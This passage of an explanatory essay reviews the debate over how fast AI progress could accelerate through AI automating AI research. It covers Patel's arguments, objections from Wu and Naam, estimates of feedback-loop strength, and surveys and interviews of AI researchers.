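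Patel's main evidence is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that such systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

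He then argues that the missing abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and they can value a new concept more than a long list of solved problems. An AI laboratory mostly wants methods that make training cheaper or models better, even if nobody understands why they work. Such progress often comes from persistence and from combining known ideas. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, after many others had already found its central mechanism useful. One AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

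The example supports Patel's view that useful combinations of known ideas go unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about the computing power needed to test them, because a new model design has to be tried on many chips, whereas a mathematical proof needs no training run. Patel's argument is therefore stronger on whether AI can find improvements than on how long each cycle takes.

The most serious objection to Patel's essay came from Cindy Wu, who wrote on X that AI can only improve a measure after someone has defined it. She argued that the hard part is turning a vague aim into a measure that a system cannot exploit, and that good measures depend on data and training environments that somebody has to build. Patel had passed over this by saying that AI would automate the data too.

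Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives three answers:

- Good measures of general ability already exist. One is how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Others are how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.
- Methods that work on one measure tend to work elsewhere. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming problems.
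- Better data need not come from experts in other fields. A study that Patel funded compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do themselves.

The third answer is the most useful because it rests on an experiment, but the experiment covered only pretraining. Wu's objection applies most strongly to later training, where a system has to learn from tasks whose results are hard to judge. The first answer also fails to address part of her objection, because a model can get much better at predicting text without getting better at deciding which research is worth doing.

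ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, quantified this disagreement by modifying the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which small-scale results will hold up at large scale, which AI can learn from repeated tests. The second is knowing whether a measure reflects what people really want. In the modified model, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve quickly, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that speed.

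The slower speed is a guess, so the model cannot show who is right. But it suggests that even if Wu is right about the difficulty, the delay could still be less than two years. Her objection would turn years into decades only if AI barely learned to choose good measures, or if people could not make up for that weakness.

### The case for slower progress

Ramez Naam (2026), a technology forecaster and novelist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive gains on particular tasks produce much smaller gains in overall progress. Keeping up the present pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources, so AI may have to improve just to prevent a slowdown.

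If the loop has to exceed a strength of 1, Naam's estimate puts it at 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison gave about 0.56, which they thought was probably too high. In the simplest version of such a model, a loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the growth that comes from other sources by

1 / (1 − s)

At Naam's values, AI would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. At a strength of 0.56, it would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report would correspond to a strength of about 0.41.

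METR's report therefore counts against both Naam's estimate and his claim, made before the report, that there were no signs of acceleration. But one year of data cannot show the loop's long-run strength, and 0.41 is still well below 1. Chan and colleagues, writing at about the same time as Naam, agreed that the loop had not reached the threshold but thought newer systems were probably approaching it.

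Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He argues against a sudden explosion, and his argument fits a takeoff of years or decades in which much of the progress comes from growing supplies of chips and money.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, also expects slower progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would be compatible with a short takeoff just before then.

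*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mostly about adoption, though the two are often counted among those who expect a slow takeoff. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly and firms are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. A laboratory could still build a far more capable system during that time. They also doubt that intelligence alone would give such a system great power, so they would dispute the consequences of a laboratory takeoff as well as its length.

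Hanson is harder to classify because he does not expect growth to stay slow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of emulated human brains, he imagined an economy that doubles roughly every month. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about ten months.

Hardly anyone in 2026 defends a takeoff of centuries. Hanson once came close to forecasting centuries, but for the arrival of human-level AI rather than the takeoff after it. In 2012 he reported asking AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way, which implied another two to four centuries. Thorstad and other critics of an intelligence explosion mostly doubt that AI would ever improve itself far beyond human level, rather than expecting the improvement to take centuries.

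Few of these people dispute that there would be a hardware surplus. They disagree most about the returns to research, which Patel and the AI Futures Project expect to be much higher than Naam does. They also disagree about whether better software would be enough without more chips.

### Surveys and interviews

Surveys of AI researchers rarely ask about takeoff itself. Vincent Müller and Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited responded. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% and 75%. Going by these medians, a takeoff of between two and thirty years was more likely than one of less than two.

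The survey that gave the dates of 2047 and 2116 had 2,778 respondents, each of whom answered only some of the questions. One question described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half of those asked gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. The argument is about how much technological progress as a whole would speed up, so accepting it does not imply a takeoff of less than five years.

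Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI building more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people. They also called this exponential growth, although growth is faster than exponential if each round brings the same proportional gain in less time.

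Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas and the hard part would be telling good ones from bad.

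Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched old objections fail, and some participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

The proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because they come from only 25 volunteers, ten of them recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic existed. The disagreement in the most recent of these forecasts is about how much each improvement makes the next one easier, whereas earlier it was about whether AI can help with research.
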